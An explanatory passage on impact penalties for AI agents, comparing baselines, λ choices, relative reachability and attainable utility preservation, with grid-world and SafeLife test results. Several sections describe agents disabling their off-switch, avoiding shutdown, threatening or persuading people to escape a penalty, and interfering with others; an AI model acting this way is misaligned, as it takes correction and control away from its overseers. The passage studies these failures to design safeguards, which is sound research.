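Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish moves along the belt towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent's task is to reach a certain square, which it can do just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt on the way. With the starting state as the baseline, an eaten dish counts as impact, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. It is also called clinginess, because the agent stops other people from changing things as well as limiting its own effects. A household robot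 penalised against this baseline would have an incentive to stop its owner from repainting the hall.

A later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), defines when an agent has an incentive to interfere. It has one if some policy scores higher than the default policy, such as doing nothing, when the task reward is removed and only the part of the reward meant to discourage side effects remains. In the restaurant, taking the dish off the belt scores higher than standing still, even without the task reward.

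### Comparing it with doing nothing

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent no longer incurs a penalty for the eaten dish.

This baseline creates a different problem, called offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own work to bring the world closer to the baseline. In another test by Krakovna and colleagues, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an unbroken vase counts as impact. Suppose the penalty for this difference is 1 unit at each of the 20 steps in the test. An agent that takes the vase off and leaves it off ends up with about 30. An agent that takes the vase off, collects the reward and puts it back on the belt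 loses only a few units, because the vase soon breaks and the world matches the baseline again. In the experiments, agents generally put the vase back whenever the deviation measure penalised taking it off.

Some clinginess also remains, because people respond to what an agent does. Suppose a robot delivers a letter with a job offer, and the person who reads it moves to another city. She would have stayed if the robot had done nothing, so the robot is penalised for her move and has an incentive to prevent it. The designer could exempt other people's choices from the penalty, but then the robot could escape it by persuading or threatening someone into doing the damage. To allow the letter but not the threat, the designer has to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable, and impact penalties were supposed to make such judgments unnecessary.

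### Comparing it one step at a time

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove the incentive to offset. This baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had acted as it did until the previous step and then done nothing. The agent receives a penalty only once for taking the vase off the belt, at the step when it does so. After that, the baseline also has the vase off the belt, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

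In its plain form, this baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would break whether or not the agent did anything at that step, so the agent is never penalised for breaking it. The usual fix is to simulate two futures, one starting after the action and the other after doing nothing, with the agent idle from then on in both. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent is penalised when it lets go.

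The repair also has a weakness, because the simulated agent can't follow one action with another. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent jumps, and the penalty is calculated as if it will do nothing about landing. They suggest simulating what the agent would really do next, for instance by using its current policy.

Krakovna and colleagues found a more serious problem, which they illustrate with an agent that has to go to a shop. When it opens the front door, wind gets in and will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The simulation predicts the broken vase as soon as the agent opens the door, so the agent receives the penalty then. Once it is outside, the default outcome is a broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door and leaves it open. The inaction baseline would give the agent a reason to close it, because the vase would still be whole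 if the agent had never gone out.

Each baseline therefore gives a bad incentive in one of the three cases:

| Baseline | Leaves the sushi alone? | Leaves the rescued vase off the belt? | Closes the door? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Doing nothing from the start | Yes | No | Yes |
| Doing nothing at the last step | Yes | Yes | No |

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline because it does not penalise the agent repeatedly for the same action or penalise it for not acting. These advantages do not solve the problem of the open door.

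### Which effects an agent should undo

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are both offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish them by the purpose of the task. The agent opened the door only to get to the shop, whereas saving the vase was the purpose of taking it off the belt.

They suggest keeping the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, instead of only once. If an unbroken vase earned the agent 3 units at every step and incurred a penalty of 1, the agent would have no reason to put it back. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward high enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also make it ignore harm that comes with the finished task. Some tasks, such as keeping a room warm, are also never finished. And an agent that earns reward for as long as it runs has an incentive to avoid being switched off.

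They propose using a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, to separate the consequences of the task from other effects. Anything caused by achieving the goal is a consequence of the task, and the agent should not undo it. The agent may undo other effects. The wind breaks the vase because the door is open, not because the agent has reached the shop, so the agent may prevent the breakage. In the belt example, the vase survives because the agent has achieved its goal, so the agent should not put the vase back on the belt.

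This rule gets both cases right, but not every consequence of a goal is welcome. If someone asks a robot to light a fire and the chimney is blocked, the smoke is a consequence of the fire, and the rule would stop the robot from clearing the smoke. The agent also needs a correct causal graph. Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend the idea to tasks without a distinct goal state.

Armstrong and Levinstein had already looked for ways to exempt intended effects. If the system's job is to send a message, the penalty can compare the world in which the system wrote the message with one in which a random generator produced the same message. The penalty then ignores the message's contents but still covers any other influence the system has on the world. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the message itself could still be very dangerous.

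They propose a safer version for stock tips. The system recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if it is switched off, a random generator picks one instead. The penalty compares only worlds in which the chosen stock did best. A random pick would be the best performer about once in a thousand tries, so the system can give a very good tip as long as the world otherwise looks as it would after a lucky guess.

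In another of their examples, two systems aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each evaluates its actions only for worlds where the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses anyway, so giving the right coordinate has little impact. Both are in fact on, so the laser hits. The method fails if the systems can detect each other running.

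### When doing nothing is dangerous

A self-driving car on a winding road will soon crash if it does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues note that, with the stepwise baseline, the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it too. If the deviation measure includes every kind of change, keeping the car on the road also counts as a large impact.

Lindner and colleagues conclude that a baseline should represent a safe policy. Doing nothing from the start is no safer if the agent takes over a car that is already moving. "Keep following the road" would be a better default, but experts would have to write such a policy for each kind of task, which takes time and isn't always possible.

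Krakovna and colleagues (2020) see the purpose of a baseline differently. They use it to represent what happens by default, so that they don't penalise the agent for outcomes it did not cause, and the default need not be safe. This works well for a robot that is crossing a room while a storm damages the roof. But doing nothing is a neutral comparison only if nobody is relying on the agent to act, and a driver who lets go of the wheel has caused the crash that follows.

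Another possible baseline is handing control to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy for agents that can delegate any decision to a human, which compares an agent's performance with the expected performance of one that always delegates. An impact penalty needs a state of the world for comparison, rather than a level of performance. A designer could adapt the idea by comparing the car's journey with one a human driver would have made, but that requires a good model of the driver.

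### Choosing λ

Suppose a robot can take a short path that earns 10 and has an impact of 8, take a long path that earns 8 and has an impact of 1, or do nothing, which earns 0 and has no impact. After the penalty, the short path is worth 10 − 8λ, the long path 8 − λ and doing nothing 0.

The long path beats the short one when

8 − λ > 10 − 8λ, so λ > 2/7, or about 0.29,

and it beats doing nothing when λ is below 8. If λ is less than 0.29 the robot takes the harmful path, and if it is more than 8 the robot stays where it is. Anything in between gives the behaviour the designer wants, so a rough guess will probably do.

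Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, quoted by Lindner and colleagues, suggest that λ expresses how far the designer believes the specified reward may be wrong, but this doesn't give a value for λ. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that did best on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but a designer who had such a measure for a real task could use it as the reward. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest weight on avoiding side effects that still let the agent complete its task. In the example, this gives a λ just under 8, which selects the long path.

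Armstrong and Levinstein warn that it may not be safe to look for this value by starting with a very high λ and lowering it until the robot moves. The designer could pass through a million settings at which the system does nothing, and the next setting could skip the useful range and produce dangerous behaviour. They also doubt that a useful range always exists. If a powerful system does anything, people may report it, discuss it and change their policies in response, so even a modest action could have a large impact.

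The baseline also affects how strong a given λ is. The penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting policy during training has the same form as an impact penalty, with a reference model as the baseline. Some developers reset the reference to the current model from time to time. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) argues that training with *k* such stages should lead to the same optimal policy as a single stage with the penalty strength divided by *k*.

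A penalty that grows with the square of the distance shows why. Moving 10 units at once incurs a penalty of 100, while moving 1 unit 10 times, with a reset after each move, incurs a total of only 10. In the experiments, resetting gave about the same reward model score as a weaker penalty would have. However, the true reward was significantly higher with resets, which the argument about optimal policies cannot explain. The paper attributes this to the course of training.

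### When every movement has a large impact

Now suppose the robot works in a place so sensitive that any movement adds 30 to its impact. The short path is then worth 10 − 38λ and the long path 8 − 31λ.

| λ | Short path | Long path | Doing nothing | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 0 | Short path |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | Short path |
| 0.27 | −0.26 | −0.37 | 0 | Nothing |
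| 0.30 | −1.4 | −1.3 | 0 | Nothing |

The long path still beats the short, harmful one only when λ is above 0.29, but by then both are worse than doing nothing. As λ rises, the robot switches from the harmful path to inaction at about 0.26 and never takes the long path. At the highest λ that still gets the task done, it now takes the harmful path.

If a movement adds *c* to the impact, the useful range of λ runs from 2/7 to 8/(1 + *c*), and it disappears when *c* reaches 27. The range becomes easy to miss well before that. When *c* is 20, it runs from 0.29 to 0.38, so a designer who starts with λ at 1 and keeps halving it goes from 0.5, where the robot does nothing, to 0.25, where it takes the short path.

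Lindner and colleagues expect this problem in chaotic environments, and think it matters most when the environment is sensitive to typical actions such as moving about. If it is sensitive only to unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, a penalty that discourages them barely interferes with the robot's normal work. They also expect more capable agents to have more trouble, because an agent that can predict its effects in detail will find more of them to avoid.

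Describing the world in less detail helps to some extent. A robot that ignores the positions of individual air molecules will not be penalised for moving them. But chaos can also change things that appear in a coarse description, such as whether it rains. Adjusting λ doesn't help with this either, since it scales the penalties for a change in the weather and a broken vase by the same factor.

Agents can also learn to do nothing, even in a calm environment, if they get no reward for the task. *RLVP* (2026) calls this the "inaction trap". When an agent was trained with a penalty and no reward for the outcome, its success rate fell to zero in every run. The paper recommends keeping the outcome reward as the main signal and penalising agents only for the actions they take.

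### Probabilities or single histories

Armstrong and Levinstein deal with chaos by comparing the probabilities of outcomes before the event. In their example, an AI makes breakfast on election day for an unpredictable voter. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits and, partly because of this, votes for Alice instead of Bob, which is enough for Alice to win a very close election. Armstrong and Levinstein do not want to count this as a high impact, because many other trivial events could have swung the election. If Alice had an even chance of winning with either breakfast, the impact is zero.

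Comparing single histories gives a very different answer from comparing probabilities. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a storm next month whether or not a robot crosses the room, but crossing changes the weather enough to make the two histories independent. There is then a 32 per cent chance that a storm happens in only one of them, and a penalty based on that pair of histories would count the difference as the robot's impact. A penalty based on probabilities would not, because the chance of a storm is the same in both cases.

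Lindner and colleagues recommended this approach in 2021 and knew of nobody who had turned it into a working penalty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) partly does so. Its penalty averages over the states the agent thinks possible and compares the averages before and after an action. It defines doing nothing as leaving the world exactly as it was, so the model leaves out changes like the customer eating the sushi.

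Whether an action counts as low impact now depends on how well the agent can predict. A system that could work out how the voter would react to apricots would no longer give Alice an even chance with either breakfast, so its choice of breakfast would count as having a large impact. That may be the right result, since such a system could decide the election on purpose. But a system that could predict the weather just as well would face the inaction problem again.

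Krakovna and colleagues have a stronger objection. They imagine a room where, on 10 per cent of occasions, a person walks in and knocks over a vase. The agent should not interfere on those occasions and should not break the vase on the other 90 per cent. Suppose the agent always stops the person but breaks the vase itself on one in nine of the occasions when the person would have left it alone. The vase still breaks 10 per cent of the time, so a comparison of probabilities gives a penalty of zero, even though the agent has both interfered and broken vases. To penalise this behaviour, the formula must compare each outcome with what would have happened on that particular occasion, holding chance fixed.

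Recent work on harm to individuals runs into the same problem. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) subtract a penalty from the expected outcome, equal to β times the probability that an individual does worse than under a reference action. In their example, four patients each face two decisions between surgery and medication. Surgery both times gives a total outcome of 30, but four of the eight decisions leave the patient worse off than medication would. Surgery followed by medication gives 29, with two such harmful decisions. The second plan is therefore better if avoiding one harmful decision is worth more than half a unit of outcome.

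Nobody can observe how the same patient would have done with the other treatment, so the method needs an assumption about how closely the two outcomes are correlated. Suppose surgery is better by 1 unit on average and both outcomes have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. Surgery then harms about 36 per cent of patients if the outcomes are uncorrelated, but about 13 per cent if their correlation is 0.9. The observed data fit both correlations equally well, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations to see whether the conclusion changes.

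For physical systems, two papers from 2026 show how a model could hold some random influences fixed. *Counterfactual World Models* considers a vehicle carried off course by a current that its model cannot detect. Suppose the model predicts that the vehicle will travel 10 metres east, but it also drifts 3 metres north. To estimate where the vehicle would have gone on another heading, the method predicts the journey on that heading and adds the same 3 metres of northward drift. The paper shows that this estimate is close to the truth over a short time, because the current's effect depends only slightly on the heading.

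In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) use such predictions to separate the effects of an agent's actions from luck during training. They find that these models are easier to learn than ordinary ones when the environment is harder to predict than the changes an action makes to it. They aim to improve learning, but the same kind of estimate could supply a stepwise baseline by predicting what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step.

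Holding every outside disturbance fixed would not remove the difficulty with chaos, because crossing the room might still lead to a storm that would not otherwise have come. A penalty that compares single histories counts that storm. Comparing probabilities instead keeps such accidents out of the penalty, but it misses an agent that swaps one broken vase for another, which comparing single histories would catch. The short predictions in the vehicle example may be a workable compromise for harms that appear quickly.

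### Limits on impact instead of a price

Lindner and colleagues point out that λ can also represent a constraint. The designer sets a maximum impact, rather than a penalty for impact, and lets the agent get as much reward as it can within that limit. This can be easier to think about, since people often state safety requirements as limits.

In the example, when movement adds 30 to the impact, no λ makes the agent take the long path, but any impact limit from 31 up to just below 38 does, because it rules out the short path and allows the long one. The limit has to apply to every run. If it applied only to the average and the agent could act at random, the agent could take the short, harmful path 82 per cent of the time and otherwise do nothing. Its average impact would be 31, within the limit, and its average reward would be about 8.2, slightly more than the long path earns. The designer also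 has to know roughly how much movement adds to the impact. If this varied between 20 and 40 from day to day, a limit of 35 would sometimes allow the short path and sometimes forbid the long one.

Another option is to rank the agent's aims. Nayebi gives an agent five aims, with deference to people first, low impact fourth and the ordinary task last. He weights them so that gains on the task cannot outweigh the safety aims, which removes the need to balance the task delicately against safety. But if the robot in the example strictly preferred lower impact, however small the difference, it would do nothing, since even the long path has some impact. For such a robot, the ranking needs to include an acceptable level of impact.

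*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) has a requirement of this kind. An action must first have acceptable effects on the person the agent is looking after, and the agent then uses its own objective to choose among the acceptable actions. The paper contrasts this with an earlier method by Saisubramanian and colleagues, which puts the task first and then reduces side effects as far as a set limit on lost performance allows.

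Putting the task first does surprisingly well in the sensitive environment. If the designer allows a loss of 2 units of reward, both paths qualify, and the agent takes the long one because it has less impact. The extra 30 applies to both paths, so it doesn't affect the choice. However, an agent with this rule will always carry out the task, even if the least harmful way of doing it is terrible, whereas an agent that put acceptability first could refuse.

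Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the price but adjust it while the agent works. Several overseers, which can be smaller models or simple checks, score each action the agent proposes and also a cautious baseline action, such as doing nothing. The penalty is the total difference between the scores. After each step, the method updates λ by the rule

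λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

where ℓₜ is the harm observed, from 0 to 1, α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate and η sets the size of the adjustments. If α is 0.05 and η is 1, a fully harmful step raises λ by 0.95 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.05. It then takes 19 harmless steps to cancel one harmful step, which keeps the long-run rate at about 1 in 20.

Overman and Bayati prove that, if a high enough λ makes the agent safe, the average harm settles at or below the target, even when an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. They tested the method on a modified set of programming tasks, where weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent with harmful aims. They also tested it on text-based games, where it substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving the reward. In both tests, the violation rate closely matched the target.

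The rule can find a useful λ only if one exists. In the ordinary version of the robot example, λ would hover around 0.29, and the robot would take the long path about 95 per cent of the time and the harmful one about 5 per cent. In the sensitive version, λ would hover around 0.26, and the robot would be idle 95 per cent of the time and take the harmful path otherwise. The rate of harm is the same, but the robot gets much less done. The method also learns from harm that has already happened and someone has noticed, so it suits frequent small mistakes much better than a single disaster. Doing nothing would also be an unsafe fallback for a car on a winding road.

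All these limits and penalties apply to one agent at a time. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that many systems could have a large impact together even if each has a small one. If a thousand robots each take a bucket of water from the same well, each has little effect on the water level, but together they may empty the well. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each system indifferent to whether the others exist, but they call this a patch for one problem and say it does not rule out other problems.

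## Ways of measuring impact, and how they did in tests

The deviation measure in an impact penalty determines which differences from the baseline count and how much. Suppose a robot's world has only four states. The robot stands on the left or the right of a room, and the vase in the room is whole or broken. In one step the robot can cross the room or, from either side, break the vase. It can always cross back, but nobody can mend the vase. A good measure should count breaking the vase as a much bigger change than crossing the room.

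### Distance between features

The simplest measure describes each state by a list of features and adds up the differences:

d(*s*, *b*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · |*f*ᵢ(*s*) − *f*ᵢ(*b*)|

Here *s* is the actual state, *b* is the baseline state, *f*ᵢ is the value of feature *i* and *w*ᵢ is its weight. For example, one feature could record which side of the room the robot is on (0 or 1), and another could record the condition of the vase (0 or 1). With equal weights, breaking the vase and crossing the room each have an impact of 1.

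Giving the vase a higher weight in the measure would help in this room, but only because the designer already knows that the vase matters. Weights also miss some important differences. Pushing a crate two squares across an open floor changes its position as much as pushing it two squares into a corner, where it is stuck for good. The better-known measures are all based on what can happen after an action, which is how these two pushes differ.

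### Relative reachability

In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues start from how easily an agent can get from one state to another. The reachability of state *y* from state *x* is

*R*(*x*; *y*) = max E[γᴺ]

where *N* is the number of steps the agent takes to get from *x* to *y*, the maximum is over all the policies it could follow, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 1, delays don't matter and *R* is the probability of ever reaching *y*.

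The most direct penalty is 1 − *R*(*s*; *b*), the unreachability of the baseline state. It penalizes crossing the room little or not at all, since the robot can cross back, and gives breaking the vase the maximum penalty of 1. But every other irreversible act gets the maximum too. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, breaking an egg counts the same as setting the kitchen on fire. An agent that has to break eggs for an omelette would then face no extra penalty for starting the fire.

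Relative reachability covers every state instead of only the baseline:

d(*s*; *b*) = (1/|*S*|) · Σₓ max(*R*(*b*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

|*S*| is the number of states. For each state *x*, the formula takes the loss in reachability compared with the baseline, counts any gain as zero, and averages the results. With γ = 1, breaking the vase has these effects:

| State | Reachability with the vase whole | Reachability after breaking it | Loss |
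|---|---|---|---|
| Left, vase whole | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, vase whole | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left, vase broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right, vase broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Breaking the vase causes an average loss of reachability of 0.5. Crossing the room has no impact, because all four states stay reachable. If γ is 0.9, delays count as well, and the impact is 0.475 for breaking the vase and 0.0475 for crossing the room.

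Relative reachability compares states one by one, so it detects substitutions that would be missed by a simpler penalty on a fall in the total number of states the agent can reach. Suppose a robot breaks a vase and puts a jug in its place. If the jug offers as many possibilities as the vase did, the total stays the same, but relative reachability still counts the loss of the states with the vase. Krakovna and colleagues raise this objection to penalising a loss of empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future.

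Relative reachability increases with the amount of damage, but it soon levels off. In a room with ten vases, breaking one makes half of all states unreachable, because that vase is whole in half of them. Breaking another makes half of the remaining states unreachable. The impact is therefore 0.5 for one broken vase, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for all ten. Breaking every vase counts only about twice as much as breaking one.

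The result also depends on how finely the designer describes the world. If the description distinguished nine ways for the pieces of the vase to lie on the floor, the room would have 20 states. Breaking the vase would make 18 of them unreachable, and the measured impact would rise from 0.5 to 0.9 even though the damage was the same. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback.

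The exact calculation also requires computing how reachable every state is from every other. A grid of 100 squares with ten vases has 102,400 states, which makes about 10 billion pairs.

### Attainable utility preservation

A designer can correct a factory robot's faulty reward function, but this is little use if the robot has already wrecked the equipment. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, therefore want the robot to preserve its ability to pursue the correct objective, even though nobody has written that objective down. They observe that abilities to achieve different goals tend to be correlated. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with every objective that needs a clean floor. A robot that preserves its ability to achieve a set of other goals will therefore probably preserve its ability to achieve the correct one.

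These other goals are called auxiliary goals. The robot does not pursue them, and the designer uses them only to measure its impact. For each auxiliary goal *i*, let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the most reward the agent could collect for that goal if it took action *a* in state *s* and did its best at the goal from then on. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The penalty is

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

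and the agent maximises

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ · penalty(*s*, *a*) / scale(*s*), where scale(*s*) = Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅).

*R* is the specified reward and λ is the penalty strength. Dividing by the scale keeps the penalty from depending on how large the auxiliary rewards are.

The four-state world could have two auxiliary goals, putting flowers in the vase and standing on the right. Each is worth 1 if the robot can still achieve it, ignoring delays. Both are achievable if the robot does nothing, so the scale is 2. Breaking the vase lowers the value of the flower goal from 1 to 0 and leaves the other at 1. The penalty is 1, and dividing by the scale gives 0.5, the same as relative reachability. But the match depends on the choice of goals. The result would be 1 if both goals needed the vase and 0 if neither did.

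Suppose the room also has a locked door with a plant behind it, and watering the plant is a third auxiliary goal. A time lock lets the robot open the door now but not later, and the robot can lock it again afterwards. Opening the door makes no state harder to reach, so with γ = 1 relative reachability gives an impact of 0. Under attainable utility preservation, opening the door raises the value of the plant goal from 0 to 1. The formula uses absolute differences, so this gain counts as a penalty of 1, and dividing by the scale gives an impact of 0.5, the same as for breaking the vase.

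Turner and colleagues penalise gains because of cases like the off-switch. Suppose people are about to switch a robot off to correct its objective. The robot will be unable to achieve any goal if it does nothing, but can still achieve all of them if it disables the switch. Compared with doing nothing, disabling the switch is a gain for every auxiliary goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. More generally, an agent that gains options gains power in the sense of the power-seeking theorem. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can hinder changes people want.

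Whether to penalise gains is a separate choice from what to measure. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both compare a set of values in the actual state with the same values in the baseline. The set has one value per state in relative reachability and one per goal in attainable utility preservation. With either measure, a designer can penalise only losses, or both losses and gains.

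### The future-task reward

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues gives a different reason for preserving options, which is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. A robot that has broken the vase cannot put flowers in it tomorrow. They therefore add a reward for how well the agent could do at a possible future task:

*r*(*s*) = β · *D*(*s*) · Σᵢ *F*(*i*) · *V*ᵢ(*s*)

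*F*(*i*) is the probability that task *i* comes next, and β sets how much future tasks matter relative to the current one. *V*ᵢ(*s*) is the expected value of γᴺ, where *N* is the number of steps the agent needs to complete task *i* from state *s*. *D*(*s*) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise. Each future task is to reach a particular state, and all are equally likely. With γ close to 1, the sum in the four-state world is about 1 while the vase is whole and about 0.5 after it breaks.

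In this form, the reward gives the agent an incentive to interfere with other people. If a customer in the conveyor-belt restaurant eats the sushi, every future task that involves it becomes impossible, so the agent would get more reward by taking the dish away.

Krakovna and colleagues work through the smallest case of this. By default, the world moves from state 0 to state 1 and can never return, but the agent can hold it in state 0, from which both states stay reachable. The agent gains by holding it there whenever

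*F*(0) > (1 − γ) · *F*(1).

If γ is 0.99, the agent has an incentive to interfere unless a future task in state 1 is at least a hundred times as likely as one in state 0.

Their solution is to imagine a reference agent that did nothing during the current task. Both agents then attempt the future task, each from its own state, and the real agent earns the reward only once both have finished:

*V*ᵢ(*s*, *b*) = E[γ^max(*N*ᵢ(*s*), *N*ᵢ(*b*))]

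If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, the reference agent can never complete a task that needs it, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it. The real agent also gains nothing by opening the time-locked door, because the reference agent cannot get through. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this reward gives the agent no incentive to interfere in a world without chance, but the proof does not extend to worlds with chance. In a world without chance, the reward also creates the same incentives as relative reachability, so it too levels off as damage accumulates.

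### Tests in grid worlds

Researchers first tested these measures between 2018 and 2020, mostly in worlds so small that an agent could learn a separate value for every action in every state. In each world, the agent could go wrong in one particular way.

In one world from the 2018 experiments, an agent has to push a box out of its way to reach a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer route pushes it to one side, where the agent can still move it. Krakovna and colleagues scored the longer route as 1 and the shortest as 0. Agents with a penalty for unreachability scored 0 with every baseline. An agent that pushes the box back ends up on the other side of it, so even the longer route is irreversible in a sense, and both routes received the maximum penalty. Relative reachability and attainable utility both scored close to 1.

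Turner and colleagues compared attainable utility preservation with relative reachability and with weakened versions of their own method in five worlds. Each world had a different possible side effect: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's off-switch, rescuing a vase and then putting it back on the belt, and stopping a pallet that was on its way to somebody. The agent earned 1 point for completing the task and lost 2 for causing the side effect, but it could not see the deduction. The auxiliary goals were 30 reward functions that gave every state a random number between 0 and 1. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome.

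| Method | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility preservation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, counting only losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same, compared with the starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The same, compared with doing nothing from the start | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same, looking only one step ahead | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
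| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

This does not show that goals are a better basis for a measure than states. The version of relative reachability that Turner and colleagues tested failed with the off-switch because it counted only losses, and with the vase because it compared the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start. They expect it would pass all five tests with their choices on both points.

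The reason the one-step version fails is less obvious. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which earns 1 per step, with a discount factor of γ. An agent that disables the switch now can collect 1/(1 − γ). An agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch at the next step and collect γ/(1 − γ), so the difference is only 1. If the comparison instead assumes that the agent keeps doing nothing, people switch it off, and the difference grows to about 1/(1 − γ). Turner and colleagues used a γ of 0.996, which makes the difference about 250.

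The researchers were surprised by how few random goals the method needed. Five were enough in the crate world. If the ability to achieve one goal were unrelated to the ability to achieve another, they would have expected to need an enormous number before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects".

In the tests, the formula also penalized the agent for reaching its goal, although doing so did no damage. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve none of its auxiliary goals. The penalty then equalled the scale, so finishing the task was worth 1 − λ, and the agent did not finish when λ was above 1.

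To test the future-task reward, Krakovna and colleagues added puzzles in which an agent collects coins and can reach them sooner by trapping boxes against the walls. They compared agents given this reward with agents given no extra reward and agents rewarded for being able to return to the starting state. In a puzzle with two boxes, the other two kinds of agent trapped both boxes, while the agent with the future-task reward trapped neither. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so the agent rewarded for reversibility had already lost that reward and gained nothing by keeping the boxes free. The agent with the future-task reward also avoided the side effects in the vase and box worlds, and when the reward used the reference agent, it did not interfere with the sushi.

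These results come from an exact calculation, which ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. A small neural network that estimated the values could handle the three-box puzzle, but it was less reliable than the exact calculation. It reduced trapped boxes there from 3 to about 1 per episode, and in the two-box puzzle it still trapped about one box every two episodes. In the sushi restaurant, adding the reference agent to the neural network version reduced interference from 64 per cent of episodes to 5 per cent.

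The grid worlds show clearly why a measure fails, because only one thing can go wrong in each. But they test for failures the researchers already had in mind. Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2018 that there might be other bad incentives they had not considered, and described avoiding the known ones as a bare minimum. Their 2018 tests did not include the open front door, a case that the stepwise baseline handles badly and that first appeared in their 2020 paper.

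### SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) ran a much harder test in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. They used SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent moves through the grid and can create or destroy cells. Its task is either to build grey patterns in marked places or to remove red cells. Green patterns are also scattered around the grid, but they do not affect the task reward. SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier grid worlds, and a small disturbance can spread unpredictably.

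The side-effect score compares the arrangement of green cells at the end of an episode with the arrangement there would have been without the agent. It measures how far cells would have to move to turn one into the other. Disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4 to the score.

Random rewards for individual states would have been far too hard to learn in a world this large. Turner and colleagues therefore made a single auxiliary goal, in three stages:

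1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps and recorded what it saw. A neural network called an autoencoder learned to compress each view into a single number from which it could roughly reconstruct the view. That number became the auxiliary reward.
2. Over the next million steps, another network learned how much of this reward an agent could obtain after each possible action.
3. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent learned its real task, with a penalty for changing how much auxiliary reward it could obtain. The penalty strength rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

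Nobody chose the auxiliary goal for its meaning. It might amount to seeking out views with many bright cells, for example.

Two of the comparison agents learned the task without a penalty, using the standard algorithms PPO and DQN. A third was penalized for the number of cells that differed from the starting state, which is a distance between features. A fourth used attainable utility preservation with a random combination of the pixels as its goal instead of the autoencoder's number. The table compares plain PPO with the main version of attainable utility preservation and with the penalty on changed cells.

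| Task | Side effects with attainable utility preservation | Its task reward | Penalty on changed cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, easy version | 28% of PPO's | Higher than PPO's | Few side effects, but less reward than attainable utility preservation |
| Building patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, but still less reward |
| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's | Usually no reward at all |
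| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects, but less reward |

The penalty on changed cells did well on side effects in three of the tasks because nothing in those worlds changed on its own, so counting changed cells was almost the same as calculating the side-effect score. Where new cells appeared at random, the penalty also covered changes the agent had not caused, and the agent moved erratically. Even in the worlds that didn't change on their own, the agent got less reward, because it was penalized as much for moving a crate it could put back as for doing lasting damage.

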